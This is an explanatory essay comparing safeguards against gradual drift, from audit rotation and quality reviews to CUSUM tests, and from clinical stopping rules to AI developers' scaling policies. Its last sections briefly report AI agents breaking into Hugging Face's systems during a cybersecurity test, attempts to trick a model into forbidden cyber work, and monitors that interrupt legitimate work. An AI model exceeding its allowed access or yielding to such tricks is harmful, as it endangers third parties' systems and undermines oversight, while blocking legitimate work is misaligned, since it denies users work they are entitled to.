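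Grant Thornton's Italian practice audited Parmalat from 1990 until 1999, when it reached the nine-year limit and Deloitte took over the group audit. But Grant Thornton kept auditing several subsidiaries (Business Report, 2004), including Bonlat, the Cayman Islands company that supposedly held the cash. Accounting Today reported in *European oversight called into question by Parmalat scandal* that the fraud may have run for about 15 years. If so, it began before Grant Thornton arrived and continued after Deloitte took over.

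Ferrarini and Giudici (2005), in *Financial Scandals and the Role of Private Enforcement*, describe an allegation that the courts had not yet ruled on. Two partners at Grant Thornton's Italian practice allegedly knew about the fraud at Parmalat, feared that Deloitte would discover it, and suggested creating Bonlat to hold fictitious assets, which Grant Thornton could go on auditing. Taipei Times (2003) reported that the head of the practice had denied any part in the fraud and called his firm a victim of it. The two partners had also audited Parmalat companies at another firm before they joined Grant Thornton in 1995, and a limit on how long a firm can keep a client does not count those earlier years. Brazil's rotation rule addresses this by barring auditors who change firms from continuing to audit their old clients.

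Parmalat is good evidence that if a rotation rule replaces a group's auditor but lets the old one keep some subsidiaries, managers can move whatever they want to hide into those subsidiaries. Deloitte could have closed this loophole itself, because Italian auditing standards already required a group's main auditor to check the work of the other auditors. Ferrarini and Giudici think it is clear that Deloitte never asked Grant Thornton how it had verified the cash.

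Parmalat is much weaker evidence about rotation itself. The old auditor stayed where it mattered most, so the case can't show that a complete change of firm fails. The allegation, if true, even suggests that people hiding a fraud feared a newcomer. But Deloitte was a newcomer responsible for the whole group, and it approved the accounts for several years. It questioned the value of a €497 million investment fund only in 2003, after investors grew suspicious and the Italian market regulator started to investigate. It is therefore hard to credit rotation with uncovering the fraud.

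### Handovers, overlap and staggered changes

Advocates of rotation reply that a company can change its auditor without losing everything the old one knew. The simplest way is a good handover. The audit firms in the GAO's survey generally expected more benefit from access to the previous team and its files than from extra testing in the early years. Nearly all thought auditing standards already allowed this access, although several complained that outgoing firms didn't always cooperate.

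Suppose a handover in the invented model raises a newcomer's starting knowledge from 60% to 80%. With d at 0.03, the best average rises from 80% to 86%, and the best term falls from seven years to five, because each change now loses less knowledge. But a newcomer who learns about the client from her predecessor may also stop questioning the things her predecessor had stopped questioning. If she starts with noticing at 94%, as though she had already served two years, the best average is only 81%, and most of the gain is lost. She would do better to form her own view of the main estimates before reading how the last team justified them.

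Another way is to have auditors overlap. From the 1920s until 1991, Canadian law required two firms to audit each chartered bank. The same pair could do no more than two audits in a row, and then one of them had to step aside for at least two years. A firm in its off years usually kept following the bank's business so that it could return quickly. Canadian officials told the GAO that the system brought regular fresh scrutiny and kept problems from festering. Two Alberta banks still failed in 1985, and Canada later dropped the system, partly because many people thought the benefits didn't justify the cost.

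Audit firms can also stagger changes within the team, so that some people who know the client always remain. An incoming partner can shadow the outgoing one, and the firm can replace the audit managers, who run the daily work, at different times from the partner. In the GAO's survey, 42% of audit committee chairs expected a significant benefit from rotating managers, but only 14% of audit firms did. Some firms said managers already moved on during their careers. The Sarbanes-Oxley rules also create some staggering, since other senior partners may stay two years longer than the lead and review partners.

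Suppose a firm staggers the terms of a team's four senior members, replacing one every two years so that each serves eight. In the model, the team would detect about 98% of errors at the higher rate of decay if it could combine its longest-serving member's knowledge with its newest member's alertness. Real teams would do worse, because the newest member is often junior and may defer to a colleague who explains that the client has always done it that way. Like partner rotation, staggering also does not reduce the firm's interest in keeping the client.

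## The case for adding an independent reviewer

A company can also keep its experienced auditor and have someone else check the work. Changing auditors improves the chance of noticing drift but loses knowledge of the client. A reviewer could in principle avoid that loss, because the audit team keeps its knowledge while the reviewer examines judgements he didn't make. How well this works depends mostly on what the reviewer gets to see and who can overrule him.

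### How an engagement quality review works

In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 1220* bars an audit firm from releasing its opinion on a listed company until someone outside the audit team has done an engagement quality review, a check of the audit's main judgements. The reviewer must know enough to have led the audit and must be independent of the company. A reviewer from the same firm must be a partner or hold an equivalent position, but the firm may bring in an outsider.

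A cooling-off rule also bars anyone who led either of the two previous audits from reviewing the current one, although some small firms are exempt. A partner who led the invented company's audit until year 5 could therefore return as reviewer in year 8, when the team would still be building on the 4.0% allowance she had approved.

The review covers these steps:

1. The reviewer talks to the lead partner and the team, and reads documents from the audit file.
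2. He evaluates the planning, including how large an error the team would treat as material.
3. He evaluates which risks the team considered significant and how it responded, along with any other significant risks he comes across himself.
4. He evaluates how the team dealt with the errors and control weaknesses it found.
5. He checks that the firm is independent of the client, that the team took advice on difficult questions, and that it told the audit committee what it should.
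6. He reads the accounts and the draft opinion, and confirms with the lead partner that nothing significant is unresolved.
7. He decides whether the documents he has read support the team's conclusions.

He may then approve the audit only if he has done all this with proper care and knows of no significant deficiency, such as missing evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. If he withholds approval, he has to record why, and the firm can't let the client use the report. But a reviewer who looks less carefully will know of fewer deficiencies, and an outsider can't easily tell whether he approved the audit because it was clean or because his review was shallow.

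Many other countries follow *International Standard on Quality Management (ISQM) 2, Engagement Quality Reviews*, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board finalised in 2020. The reviewer needs competence, authority and enough time, as set out in the Australian text from AUASB. A former lead partner must wait at least two years before reviewing the same client, and IESBA, the international ethics board for accountants, has its own guidance supporting this condition. A reviewer whose concerns remain unresolved must tell a designated person at the firm that the review can't be completed, and the lead partner can't date the report until the review is complete.

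### What inspectors and researchers have found

In *Engagement Quality Review*, PCAOB staff found that reviewers became involved earlier in audits after AS 1220 took effect, and found some evidence that audits improved. They warned that this evidence couldn't show that the rule caused the improvement. The rule arrived soon after the financial crisis, when much else was changing, and it applied to all listed companies at once, leaving no similar group for comparison. Large American firms had also used a looser second-partner review for years, so the comparison is between two kinds of review and can't show what happens without one.

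Inspection results seem less favorable to reviewers. Compliance Week, in *PCAOB: Auditors ‘falling short’ on engagement quality reviews*, reported that 42% of the firms the PCAOB inspected in 2022 had drawn a criticism related to these reviews. The number of large American firms with a deficiency rose by 33% in a year, but that group has only six members, so the number must have gone from three to four. The 42% is a share of firms, so it could include a firm with one poor review among many good ones.

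Still, when inspectors find a serious flaw in an audit, a reviewer has normally approved it, because the firm couldn't have released the report otherwise. Nobody has a count of the errors that reviewers stopped, and the public never hears about it when a reviewer makes the team do more work. Inspection results therefore show that reviewers miss things, but not how much worse audits would be without them.

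Reviewers may also get used to a client. In an experiment by Favere-Marchesi and Emby (2005), *The Impact of Continuity on Concurring Partner Reviews*, partners acting as returning reviewers were less likely than those acting as new reviewers to conclude that an acquired business had lost value. The experiment used a single hypothetical case, so it's weak evidence, but it fits the American rule that review partners must also rotate.

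### Reading the file or repeating the work

Under AS 1220, the reviewer relies on documents and conversations with the team. He doesn't have to contact the company or test a transaction, so he sees the client largely as the team has described it. For the invented company, he might see only the last two allowances, and not the original 5.0% or the payment records that nobody pulled. That makes it harder for him to find risks the team overlooked, which is part of his job.

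A simple formula shows how much this matters:

share of errors that survive = m × (1 − v × c)

Here m is the share of errors that the team misses, v is the share of those missed errors that are visible in the material the reviewer sees, and c is the chance that he catches a visible one. Suppose the team misses 20% of errors and the reviewer catches 60% of those visible to him. If he repeats the work and every missed error is visible, 8% of errors remain. If he only reads a file in which 30% of the missed errors are visible, 16.4% remain. Even if he caught every visible error in the file, 14% would remain, which is still more than after the imperfect repeat. These numbers are invented, and a real repeat would do less well because some errors are hard for anyone to find.

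The person who repeats the work also has to be someone who doesn't know the first answer. In 2004 an FBI examiner matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. Two FBI colleagues and a court-appointed expert agreed, and all three knew that the first examiner had declared a match. Spanish police then matched the print to someone else, and the FBI apologised.

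In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners declared a false match in 0.1% of the comparisons where the prints came from different people, and missed 7.5% of true matches. Second opinions from other examiners who had judged the same pairs separately would have exposed all the false matches and most of the missed ones. The study shows how well independent review can work, but not how much worse review is when the second examiner can see the first answer, because it didn't test that.

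In practice, independence is easy to lose. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched nurses give drugs at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses, but only 36 of those got an independent check. In 3,296 cases, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second. Where a check was compulsory, errors were about as common in doses with a double-check as in doses without a complete one. Nurses who double-checked when they didn't have to made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful anyway. The study included too few independent checks to settle whether they work, but it shows that requiring a second nurse to check doesn't guarantee that the check will be independent.

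### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast screening offers much better data, because later tests and diagnoses show which readers were right. In many European programmes, two radiologists or other trained readers examine each mammogram, and a further reader or a panel settles disagreements. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) analysed a year of results for 805,206 women at 33 English centres. Of the 7,055 cancers that screening found, 627, or 8.9%, were spotted only by the second reader. Arbitration removed more recalls than the second reader added, since the first readers wanted to recall 4.76% of women for more tests and only 4.08% were recalled after arbitration. The additional cancers tended to be smaller and less aggressive, so detecting them early is worth less than the 8.9% suggests.

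English breast screening centres differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared the two arrangements using data on about 1.1 million women at 43 centres. When the first reader wanted a recall, the second was more likely to agree if that decision was visible. Where it was hidden, the overall odds of recall were about 8% lower, with no clear difference in the number of cancers found. The centres may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. It supports the claim that people copy a first answer they can see, but the harm here seems to have been mostly unnecessary recalls.

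The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether software could take over most of the second reader's work. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores and the software's marks on suspicious areas.

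| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the first three results in The Lancet Digital Health, and Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the last in The Lancet. The trial's main measure was the number of cancers that appeared between screenings, since these include cancers that readers missed. The AI group had 12% fewer, with an uncertainty range from 35% fewer to 18% more. This showed that the new method was not much worse than double reading, but not that it was better at preventing these cancers.

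MASAI is weak evidence that one reader is enough, because both a radiologist and software still examined every mammogram in the AI group. The software had no access to the radiologist's answer, but the radiologist saw the software's, so the trial can't separate the value of an independent reading from the value of a good hint. It tested one product in one country. None of these screening studies tests gradual drift, because the first reader usually hasn't watched the same woman's scans change and approved each step.

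### Fresh eyes on fetal heart traces

UK maternity units use a second person to guard against something close to drift. During some labours, a machine continuously records the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions. A midwife who has watched the recording for hours may accept a slow deterioration that would worry a colleague who had just walked in. Under *Fetal monitoring in labour*, a 2022 guideline from the health guidance body NICE, another clinician gives each hourly assessment a "fresh eyes" review in person before the next one is due.

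A colleague new to the case who looks only at the latest readings can still miss the change. A fetal heart rate of 150 beats a minute is within the normal range of 110 to 160, so she would have no reason to object unless she knew that it was 125 when labour began. The same guideline treats a rise of 20 beats a minute or more since the start of labour or the last hourly review as a warning sign. The colleague also often sees the midwife's classification before giving hers, so she is usually reviewing a conclusion rather than reaching her own.

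There is little evidence for fresh-eyes checks. There seems to be no randomised trial of them, and local evaluations often measure whether staff did the checks, not whether outcomes for babies improved.

The nearest large trial is INFANT, reported in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour* (INFANT Collaborative Group, 2017). It randomly assigned 47,062 women in the UK and Ireland to ordinary monitoring or to monitoring with software that analysed the trace and alerted staff to problems. Software doesn't get tired or defer to a senior midwife, yet 0.7% of babies in each group died or suffered serious harm of the kinds the trial counted. Perhaps staff already recognised the bad traces, or acted on them too late, or the traces are a poor guide to which babies are in danger. A colleague might do better than an alert, since she can argue and help. But after INFANT it is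 hard to assume that an added reviewer will save lives just by noticing more problems.

### An engineering authority for the space shuttle

Some reviewers are supposed to have more power than a second reader. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The original design rules did not allow the fuel tank to shed foam, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found foam loss on 65 of the 79 flights it had pictures of. Each safe return had made the next loss look more acceptable, until managers treated foam strikes largely as a maintenance problem.

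The shuttle programme had plenty of reviewers, but its safety staff depended on it for funding. The board recommended an engineering authority funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would own the technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also analyse trends, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. This goes well beyond engagement quality review, because the programme would no longer decide which problems to write down.

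NASA put its chief engineer in charge of an independent technical authority and made named engineers responsible for particular systems. It later moved much of this work into the engineering departments of its field centres. The engineers' pay still came from outside the programme's budget, but the authority was less separate than the board had wanted.

The reform's hardest test came in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had fixed another source of foam loss. The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely. The reform had brought their objection to Griffin, who had to answer it openly, but it had not given them a veto.

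The shuttle's 22 flights after Columbia, all without the loss of a crew, are weak evidence that the authority made it safer. NASA also redesigned parts of the tank, inspected the shuttle in orbit and planned rescue missions. Even at the earlier rate of two shuttles lost in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row is about two in three.

### Shared responsibility, deference and cost

Critics of second reviewers worry that the lead partner and the reviewer will rely on each other. The partner may take less care because a reviewer will look at the file, while the reviewer may assume that a competent team has done the work. In the invented figures, a reviewer who reads a thin file cuts surviving errors from 20% to 16.4%. But if his presence leads the team to miss 25% of errors instead of 20%, then 20.5% survive, slightly more than with no reviewer.

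Under AS 1220, the lead partner stays responsible for the audit, and the reviewer can't make decisions for the team. This makes it clear who is to blame for a bad audit, but it doesn't stop people from being less careful because someone else is also checking. Having each person write down their answers separately is a better protection, because a manager can compare them and see who missed what, as breast-screening programmes do. Regulators can enforce the review requirement most easily when a firm skips the review altogether. An SEC enforcement official called a missing reviewer a classic fundamental failure, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*. A regulator will find it much harder to prove that a reviewer took part but barely checked the work.

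Deference is probably the more serious problem in auditing. The reviewer is often a partner in the same firm and shares in its profits, and the lead partner may one day review the reviewer's own audits. If the reviewer objects a few days before the accounts are due, he embarrasses a colleague and angers a client. An objection is less dramatic if he gets involved earlier, so the PCAOB staff's finding on this point is encouraging. A firm could also make the reviewer write down his own estimate of the riskiest figures before he sees the team's, or use an outsider whose career doesn't depend on the firm.

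The extra cost depends on how much work the reviewer repeats. PCAOB staff found that AS 1220 added very few reviewer hours compared with the total hours in an average audit. Repeating a whole audit would roughly double the cost, but a firm could have someone rebuild only the two or three most important estimates without seeing the team's figures. For the invented company, that would mean recalculating the bad-debt allowance from the payment records. MASAI, which saved the second human reader for the riskiest cases, is an encouraging precedent, although auditors would need an equally good way of identifying those cases.

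### The outside evaluator that the PCAOB dropped

The PCAOB recently considered having an outsider review a firm's quality control instead of a single audit. QC 1000, a standard it adopted in 2024, requires audit firms to evaluate and report on their own systems for producing good audits. Firms that audit more than 100 listed companies (there were 14 such firms in 2023) would have had to appoint at least one independent person to assess the main judgements in that self-evaluation. In a June 2026 statement, *Inviting Broader Stakeholder Perspectives on Proposed Amendments to QC 1000*, board member George Botic traced the idea of independent voices inside audit firms back at least to a 2008 Treasury committee.

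Audit firms objected to the evaluator, and some told the PCAOB that they struggled to find qualified people. Peirce (2024), then a member of the SEC, which must approve PCAOB standards, had asked what would happen if the evaluator and the firm disagreed. The question was fair, because an evaluator with no stated power to block anything is weaker than an engagement quality reviewer. In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping the requirement, and the Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents audit firms, supported the change. The PCAOB (2026) adopted the change on 9 September, and the SEC approved it on 2 November, according to Bramwell (2026) in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*. The requirement will therefore disappear before the standard takes effect on 15 December.

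The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, conceded that an outsider could bring a fresh perspective. But Ho reported in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that Logothetis doubted the evaluator would reliably resist a firm's commercial pressures, because the firm would choose and pay the evaluator and could remove them. A proper safeguard would need independent control over the evaluator's appointment and pay, which Logothetis thought would be hard to arrange in a private firm.

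He was right about the incentives, but the same objection applies to auditing, since companies choose and pay their auditors. It applies even more to an engagement quality reviewer who is a partner in the audit firm. The objection is a better argument for protecting the evaluator than for having none, unless the protection really is impractical.

The cost argument was also uncertain. Jeffrey Mahoney, writing for the PCAOB's investor advisers, argued that the board had overstated the cost by basing it on the pay of directors at very large companies, whose job is much broader. Botic voted for the amendments as a whole but was disappointed by this one. The board had considered keeping the evaluator only for firms with more than 500 listed clients, and he doubted that cost would be a serious problem for the five firms affected.

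Logothetis pointed out that firms and audit committees can still hire an independent reviewer if they think one is worth the money. Some firms had given outsiders advisory roles before the rule existed. But firms that welcome criticism are the most likely to do this voluntarily, and a requirement would have mattered most for firms that don't.

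## The case for fixed limits and fixed baselines

Neither a new auditor nor an outside reviewer would have caught the drift in the allowance example by comparing the last two figures. People who favour fixed limits and baselines therefore care less about who checks the figures than about what the figures are compared with. The weakness of a fixed limit or baseline is that somebody has to choose it, and somebody can change it later.

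### Yearly errors and accumulated errors

Accountants had to settle a version of this question for small errors that a company knows about but leaves uncorrected. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) describes a company whose overstatement of a liability grows by $20 a year for five years. Under the "rollover" method, the company counts only the $20 error that arose this year and decides that it is too small to matter. Under the "iron curtain" method, it counts the whole $100 error now on its balance sheet.

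The rollover method is a rolling baseline, and it fails the same way as the auditor's rule in the allowance example. The SEC's staff knew of companies whose errors had grown so large that correcting them in one year would have materially distorted that year's profit. Some had concluded that the errors should stay on the balance sheet forever.

The iron curtain method also misses some errors. If the company corrects the full $100 in year 5, $80 of the correction belongs to earlier years, so year 5's profit is wrong by $80, but the method doesn't count that as an error. The accumulated error can also be smaller than the error in a single year's revenue. In the staff's second example, a company books $110 of sales a year too early, and the next year it does the same with $50. Revenue in the second year is $60 too low, but the balance sheet is out by only $50. The staff told companies to measure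 errors both ways and to correct the accounts if either result is material.

This guidance covers errors rather than honest changes in estimates, so it would not catch the invented company's allowance unless someone first showed that the lower rates were wrong. It did lead companies to disclose old errors they had waived, and *Investors' Response to Revelations of Prior Uncorrected Misstatements* found that investors reacted badly to the news. The reaction was linked to whether the current auditor had waived the error and to how important the client was to the auditor. Investors may therefore have been responding to doubts about the auditor's independence as much as to the sums involved.

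### The cumulative-sum test

To catch slow drift, someone has to add up small departures from a baseline while allowing for ordinary variation. The statistician E. S. Page published a method for this in 1954, the cumulative-sum or CUSUM test, and hospitals now use versions of it to follow deaths after surgery. For a figure that shouldn't fall, the formula is:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + (baseline − x_t) − k)

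Here x_t is the figure in year t, and S_t is a running total of how far the figures have fallen short of the baseline. Each year the auditor adds the latest shortfall and subtracts a small slack, k, so that trivial shortfalls don't build up. If the total would go below zero, she sets it to zero so that good years don't offset later bad ones. The alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a chosen limit, h.

Suppose the invented company's allowance normally varies around 5.0% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and the auditor chooses k = 0.1 and h = 1.0. If random variation is left out, the totals for a fast decline and a slow one look like this:

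| Year | Allowance falling by 0.2 a year | S_t | Allowance falling by 0.05 a year | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.80% | 0.10 | 4.95% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.60% | 0.40 | 4.90% | 0 |
| 3 | 4.40% | 0.90 | 4.85% | 0.05 |
| 4 | 4.20% | 1.60 (alarm) | 4.80% | 0.15 |
| 5 | – | – | 4.75% | 0.30 |
| 6 | – | – | 4.70% | 0.50 |
| 7 | – | – | 4.65% | 0.75 |
| 8 | – | – | 4.60% | 1.05 (alarm) |

A simpler method is a control chart that triggers an alarm when one year's figure is more than three standard deviations below the baseline, which here means below 4.4%. The chart also catches the fast decline in year 4. But it catches the slow one only in year 13, five years after CUSUM, because it tests each year separately, without counting the small shortfalls in earlier years.

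CUSUM would be less impressive if it did this by raising more false alarms. Statisticians compare tests by their average run length, which SAS, a statistics software company, defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. A good test has a long average run length when nothing is wrong and a short one after a real shift. The standard figures below are for the auditor's settings, which are equivalent to k = 0.5 and h = 5 standard deviations. Both tests detect only falls.

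| | CUSUM | Three-standard-deviation chart |
|---|---|---|
| Average observations before a false alarm | about 930 | about 740 |
| Average observations to detect a lasting fall of one standard deviation | about 10 | about 44 |

*Average Run Length (ARL)*, from another software company, SigmaXL, gives an average of about 370 observations per false alarm for the chart because it counts alarms in both directions. The wait for a false alarm varies widely around these averages. When SigmaXL simulated a CUSUM test tuned to the same average of 370, half the false alarms came within 255 observations.

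With one set of accounts a year, ten observations take ten years. To detect drift sooner, the auditor could use quarterly figures if the company has them, or lower h. According to SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM*, a lower h detects small shifts sooner but produces more false alarms. Setting h at 0.4 instead of 1.0 would move the alarm for the slow decline from year 8 to year 6, but it would also produce a false alarm about every 39 observations. That is a good trade for a single estimate, but an auditor who tracked 50 estimates at one client would get more than one false alarm a year, compared with about one every 19 years with h at 1.0.

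CUSUM is also hard to exploit, even for managers who know its settings. They could hold the allowance at 4.9% forever without setting off an alarm, but any lower rate would eventually trigger one. Under the chart they could hold it at 4.4%, and under the auditor's original rule they could cut it by 0.5 points a year and reach zero in ten years.

The run lengths are right only if each figure varies independently around a known baseline. A bad-debt allowance doesn't, because managers choose it with last year's figure in mind and a boom or a recession can affect customers for several years. The real rate of false alarms would probably be higher. CUSUM also can't show whether 5.0% was the right allowance to begin with. If the company was already too optimistic in year 0, it can stay that optimistic without triggering an alarm.

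### Stopping rules in clinical trials

A CUSUM alarm starts an inquiry, whereas a bright line is supposed to determine what happens next. Medical researchers use bright lines to decide whether to end a trial early. Interim results fluctuate, and the people running a trial usually want the treatment to work. If they tested for a benefit at the usual 5% level at five points during the trial and stopped at the first success, a useless treatment would appear to work about 14% of the time.

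Trial designers therefore set stricter limits before the trial starts. These are limits on the p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the treatment does nothing. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule with five looks at the data, the p-value must be below about 0.000005 at the first look, 0.001 at the second, 0.008 at the third, 0.023 at the fourth and 0.041 at the last. This keeps the overall chance of a false success at 5%. A simpler rule, Haybittle–Peto, requires a p-value below 0.001 at every look before the last. In large trials, an independent committee usually sees the results for each group but the sponsor and the doctors do not, so the people with most to gain from a positive result don't apply the rule.

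Researchers can set limits for harm as well as benefit. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, ended a trial of combined hormone therapy in 16,608 women about three years early. Breast cancers had crossed a limit set in advance, and a combined index of benefits and harms also suggested that the harms outweighed the benefits. Many doctors had been prescribing the hormones because they believed the treatment protected the heart.

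Monitoring committees treat these limits as strong guidance rather than as automatic triggers. A committee may let a trial continue past the limit for benefit to learn about long-term safety, or stop it because of an unforeseen harm. This flexibility is sensible, and because the limit is written down, the committee still has to justify departing from it. However, trials that stop early for benefit tend to exaggerate it, because a lucky run of results makes a trial more likely to cross the limit.

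Stopping rules for trials have advantages that few other fixed limits share. A trial has a definite end and a few outcomes that researchers can define in advance, and regulators and journals can notice if a sponsor rewrites the protocol after seeing the results. Companies, by contrast, publish accounts every year for as long as they exist, and the errors in those accounts take too many forms to list beforehand.

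### The 5% rule in accounting

Many companies and auditors used a numerical limit to decide whether an error is material. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) gives the example of a company whose managers and auditor leave errors that overstate its profit by 4% uncorrected, because of a rule of thumb that anything under 5% is immaterial. The SEC's staff accepted such a percentage as a first step in the analysis, but warned that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

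The staff issued this warning because some companies were deliberately using a limit meant to spare auditors from chasing trivial errors. Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, complained that companies "intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling" and then call them too small to matter, according to FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*. Under a 5% limit, a company that earns $100 million could invent $4.9 million of profit. The SEC said companies were increasingly using "immaterial" adjustments to manage earnings.

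Figures can crowd just below a limit without anyone cheating. When English emergency departments had to deal with most patients within four hours, departures bunched in the last few minutes before the deadline, but many patients also left sooner than they otherwise would have. Still, a figure just inside a limit deserves more suspicion than one far inside it, and an auditor who checks only whether each figure passed will treat the two alike.

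A numerical limit also misses any harm it doesn't measure. The 5% rule measures only the size of an error, but the SEC's staff listed several ways a small error can matter a great deal. An error of 1% can turn a loss into a profit, hide a missed forecast, keep a company within the terms of its loans or earn its managers a bonus. It can also mask a change in a trend, which is directly relevant to gradual drift.

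The bulletin called for judgement that considers all the circumstances. The American accounting standard-setter had likewise rejected a general formula, reasoning that only people with all the facts can decide what is material. But this returns the decision to an auditor whom the client pays, which is a large part of why people want a fixed limit. A one-way limit would be a reasonable compromise. Auditors could insist that companies correct every error above 5%, without automatically accepting smaller ones. Managers could then no longer use the limit as an excuse, and auditors could not talk themselves into accepting a large error.

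### Anthropic and the pledge to pause

A fixed limit can also fail because the people it constrains move it once it becomes hard to keep. NASA kept flying the shuttle despite its own rule against foam loss. Limits in bank loans are better protected, because the borrower can't change them alone. A lender might require a company to keep its debts below four times its yearly earnings, and can demand its money back if the company breaks this term. Lenders often waive the breach instead, usually for a fee or a higher interest rate. AI developers' limits on their own models are closer to NASA's, because the company that has to obey the limit also wrote it.

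Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, the policy required stricter safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses.

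Anthropic (2026) said that capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also thought that a single company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for later thresholds. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

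Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a version of crowding below the line, but it works through a company's judgement of ambiguous tests rather than the numbers in its accounts.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises unconditionally to keep protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as its current ones, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It will also delay development if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its leading competitors can make such a case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. But it has no commitment to delay if competitors are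 close behind with weak safeguards, which is when Anthropic thinks a pause would do the most damage.

The old pledge was never as firm as many people believed. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and Williams and Freund note that the second extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Other requirements also softened, according to the policy's change log. In 2024 the threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without help became a checkpoint for further tests, and the time allowed between full evaluations rose from three months to six. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from the threats its security standard had to withstand. It gave reasons for all these changes and added new thresholds, including one for models that speed up AI research. But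 someone who compared each version only with the previous one could have approved every change and missed how far the policy had moved since 2023.

The final change was too large to go unnoticed, and Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments because of it. They too reacted negatively at first, but came to think that an honest revision was better than a promise the company would not keep, and they had already doubted that it would ever pause. That is a fair defence of the revision. It is also a strong argument against relying on limits a company sets for itself, because Anthropic removed the pledge before reaching the thresholds at which it would have been hardest to keep.

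### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI kept its threshold and announced that a model had crossed it. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. A model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies this requirement even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. In cybersecurity, OpenAI classifies a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

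On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold, and it began to monitor all use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model to receive that rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September.

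The restrictions were real and had drawbacks. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and planned to extend access to others doing defensive work. It trained the model to refuse more requests, and Astra turned down 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also warned that its monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. In November it rated a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical and released it only to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

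It is hard to know how much of this the threshold caused. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and Astra's possible Critical status as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. After such a public failure, OpenAI might have done much of this even without a threshold.

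The two companies' limits required different things, so it would also be unfair to conclude that OpenAI keeps its limits and Anthropic doesn't. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal advisory group recommends whether they do, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI could meet this requirement with several weeks of extra work, while Anthropic's pledge could have meant stopping without knowing when it could resume. The Critical threshold held in its first test partly because it was easier to obey. It triggered extra precautions but left the decision to release the model to judgement, so it is only partly a bright line.

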